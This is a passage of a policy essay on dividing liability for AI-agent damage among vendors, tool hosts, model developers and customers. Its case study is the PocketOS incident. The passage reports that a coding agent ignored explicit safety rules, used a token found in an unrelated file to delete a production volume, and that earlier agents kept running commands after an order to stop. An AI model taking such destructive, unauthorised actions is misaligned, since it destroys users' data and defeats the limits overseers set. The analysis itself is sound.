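Many incidents involve more than one of these failures, which is the main argument for shared liability. Shared liability also helps the victim when one of the companies can't pay. But if nobody knows their share in advance, each party may leave precautions to the others, and a dispute over the shares can cost more than the damage. Assigning each precaution to a particular party beforehand, as the table does, would leave less to argue about.

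### Dividing the PocketOS loss

Four parties could have prevented the PocketOS deletion or limited the damage. Railway recovered the data, so the main losses were a weekend without current records and the work of rebuilding them.

| Party | What it knew beforehand | Its cheapest fix | What it changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway (vendor) | Its API deleted volumes immediately, and another customer had lost data that way | Extend the dashboard's 48-hour undo to the API | Added the undo and delayed the deletion of backups |
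| Cursor (host) | Its agents had ignored limits before, by Crane's account | Ask before a command that deletes something on an outside service | Nothing that Crane or Railway mentions |
| Anthropic (model developer) | Its models sometimes go beyond their instructions | More training, with no guarantee | Nothing that Crane or Railway mentions |
| PocketOS (customer) | The data was live and the token was in a file, but not what the token allowed | Keep a nightly copy with another provider | Restored an old backup and rebuilt records by hand |

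Railway should bear the largest share of the responsibility. It had already built the undo period and only needed to apply it to another route, which it did in less than a week once the case became public. Keeping a deleted volume for two more days costs very little. Railway's chief executive seems not to have known about the gap, since Crane quotes his first reaction as "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." But at least one employee knew about it from the earlier customer's loss.

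Railway was also encouraging customers to connect agents. Crane notes that it promoted its MCP server the day before the deletion. Abdelwahab describes a feature called Guardrails that lets administrators disable certain actions for other members of a team, but at the time it covered only two actions, which involved public web addresses and network connections, not deletion. Railway has said it will make the choice of token clearer.

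Cursor's share of the responsibility depends partly on what it promised. Crane quotes its documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, and customers who read that may take fewer precautions of their own. He also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict agents, after an agent kept running commands despite an order to stop. The agent sent the deletion as a typed command to another company's API, and a host can't know what every such command does. But this one contained the word `volumeDelete` and used a token from an unrelated file, so Cursor could reasonably have asked the user first.

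Anthropic's share is the hardest to judge. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules and was using Anthropic's most capable model at the time, so a customer could hardly have chosen better. Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. Better training might have prevented this deletion, but nobody can estimate what it would have cost, and the same model would have done much less harm if the deletion could have been undone for a set period. These are reasons to assign Anthropic a smaller share than Railway or Cursor.

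PocketOS should bear part of the loss because it kept no recent backup with another provider, which would have cost it very little. Crane complains that Railway stored backups in the volume they were meant to protect, but Railway had warned customers about this in its documentation. PocketOS is less to blame for the token, since by Crane's account the screen showed no warning that it could do more than manage web domains.

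The car rental firms could have done the least to prevent the damage. The payment system kept billing some of the newer firms even though their accounts were missing from the restored database. The firms would normally seek compensation from PocketOS, the company they pay, and PocketOS could then try to recover the money from Railway. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

Existing law wouldn't divide the loss this way. If a court applied the idea behind the US electronic transactions act, it would treat the deletion as PocketOS's act, because PocketOS's tool sent the command with PocketOS's token. The new EU directive wouldn't help a similar company in Europe, because it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. The outcome would depend mainly on PocketOS's contract with Railway, and vendors usually limit what they owe in their contracts.

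### Would liable vendors withhold too much?

The main objection to making vendors pay is that they would stop offering useful functions. Bank of America, for example, has already limited agents' access to deposits until it can establish who is liable for the payments they authorise, according to Albu. Banks also have a commercial reason to limit access, since they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

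In the earlier deletion example with a 30-day undo period, each deletion saves the customer $2 and causes an expected loss of 50 cents, for a net gain of $1.50. Suppose the vendor earns 5 cents from each deletion. If it had to pay for the damage from every unintended one, it would lose an average of 45 cents per deletion, so it would withhold the function even though customers benefit from it.

The vendor could charge 50 cents a call to cover the risk, and customers would still gain more than they paid. But careful customers would then pay for damage caused by careless ones, because the vendor can't tell which customers supervise their agents. Like an insurer, the vendor might also have to pay many claims at once.

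Holding vendors liable only for missing safeguards avoids much of this. A vendor with a 30-day undo period would owe nothing for the rare deletion that nobody noticed in time. A vendor that deleted data immediately would owe for every unintended deletion, which comes to $50 a call in the example. It would then be cheapest for the vendor to build the undo period and offer the function. The customer would bear the remaining loss of 50 cents a call and still gain $1.50.

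US law already has versions of this rule. The 1999 act lets a shopper cancel a mistaken order only if the shop's program gave no chance to correct it, so a shop can avoid that risk by adding a confirmation screen. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the US law firm FKKS expects people to argue that an agent was defective because it lacked guardrails or didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. Courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. That would be easy to answer in Railway's case, because its own dashboard already had one.

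The rule should also cover every route to a function. Railway's MCP server had no tool for deleting a volume, so Railway would have owed nothing for the deletion under a rule that covered only the functions vendors offer to agents. That narrower rule would reward vendors for leaving a function off their MCP server, even if an old API with no undo stayed open to any agent that found a token.

A vendor could comply with a list of required safeguards in name only, for example by adding a `confirm` input, describing it as human approval, and letting the model fill it in. A court or regulator should therefore ask whether a safeguard would have stopped or reversed the call in question, not just whether the vendor had one. The list would also need regular updates, and a requirement that costs Google almost nothing might keep a two-person company from offering a function at all. A small vendor could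 meet the requirement for deletion with a trash folder, but for payments it would probably have to rely on a payment provider that already enforces limits and approvals.
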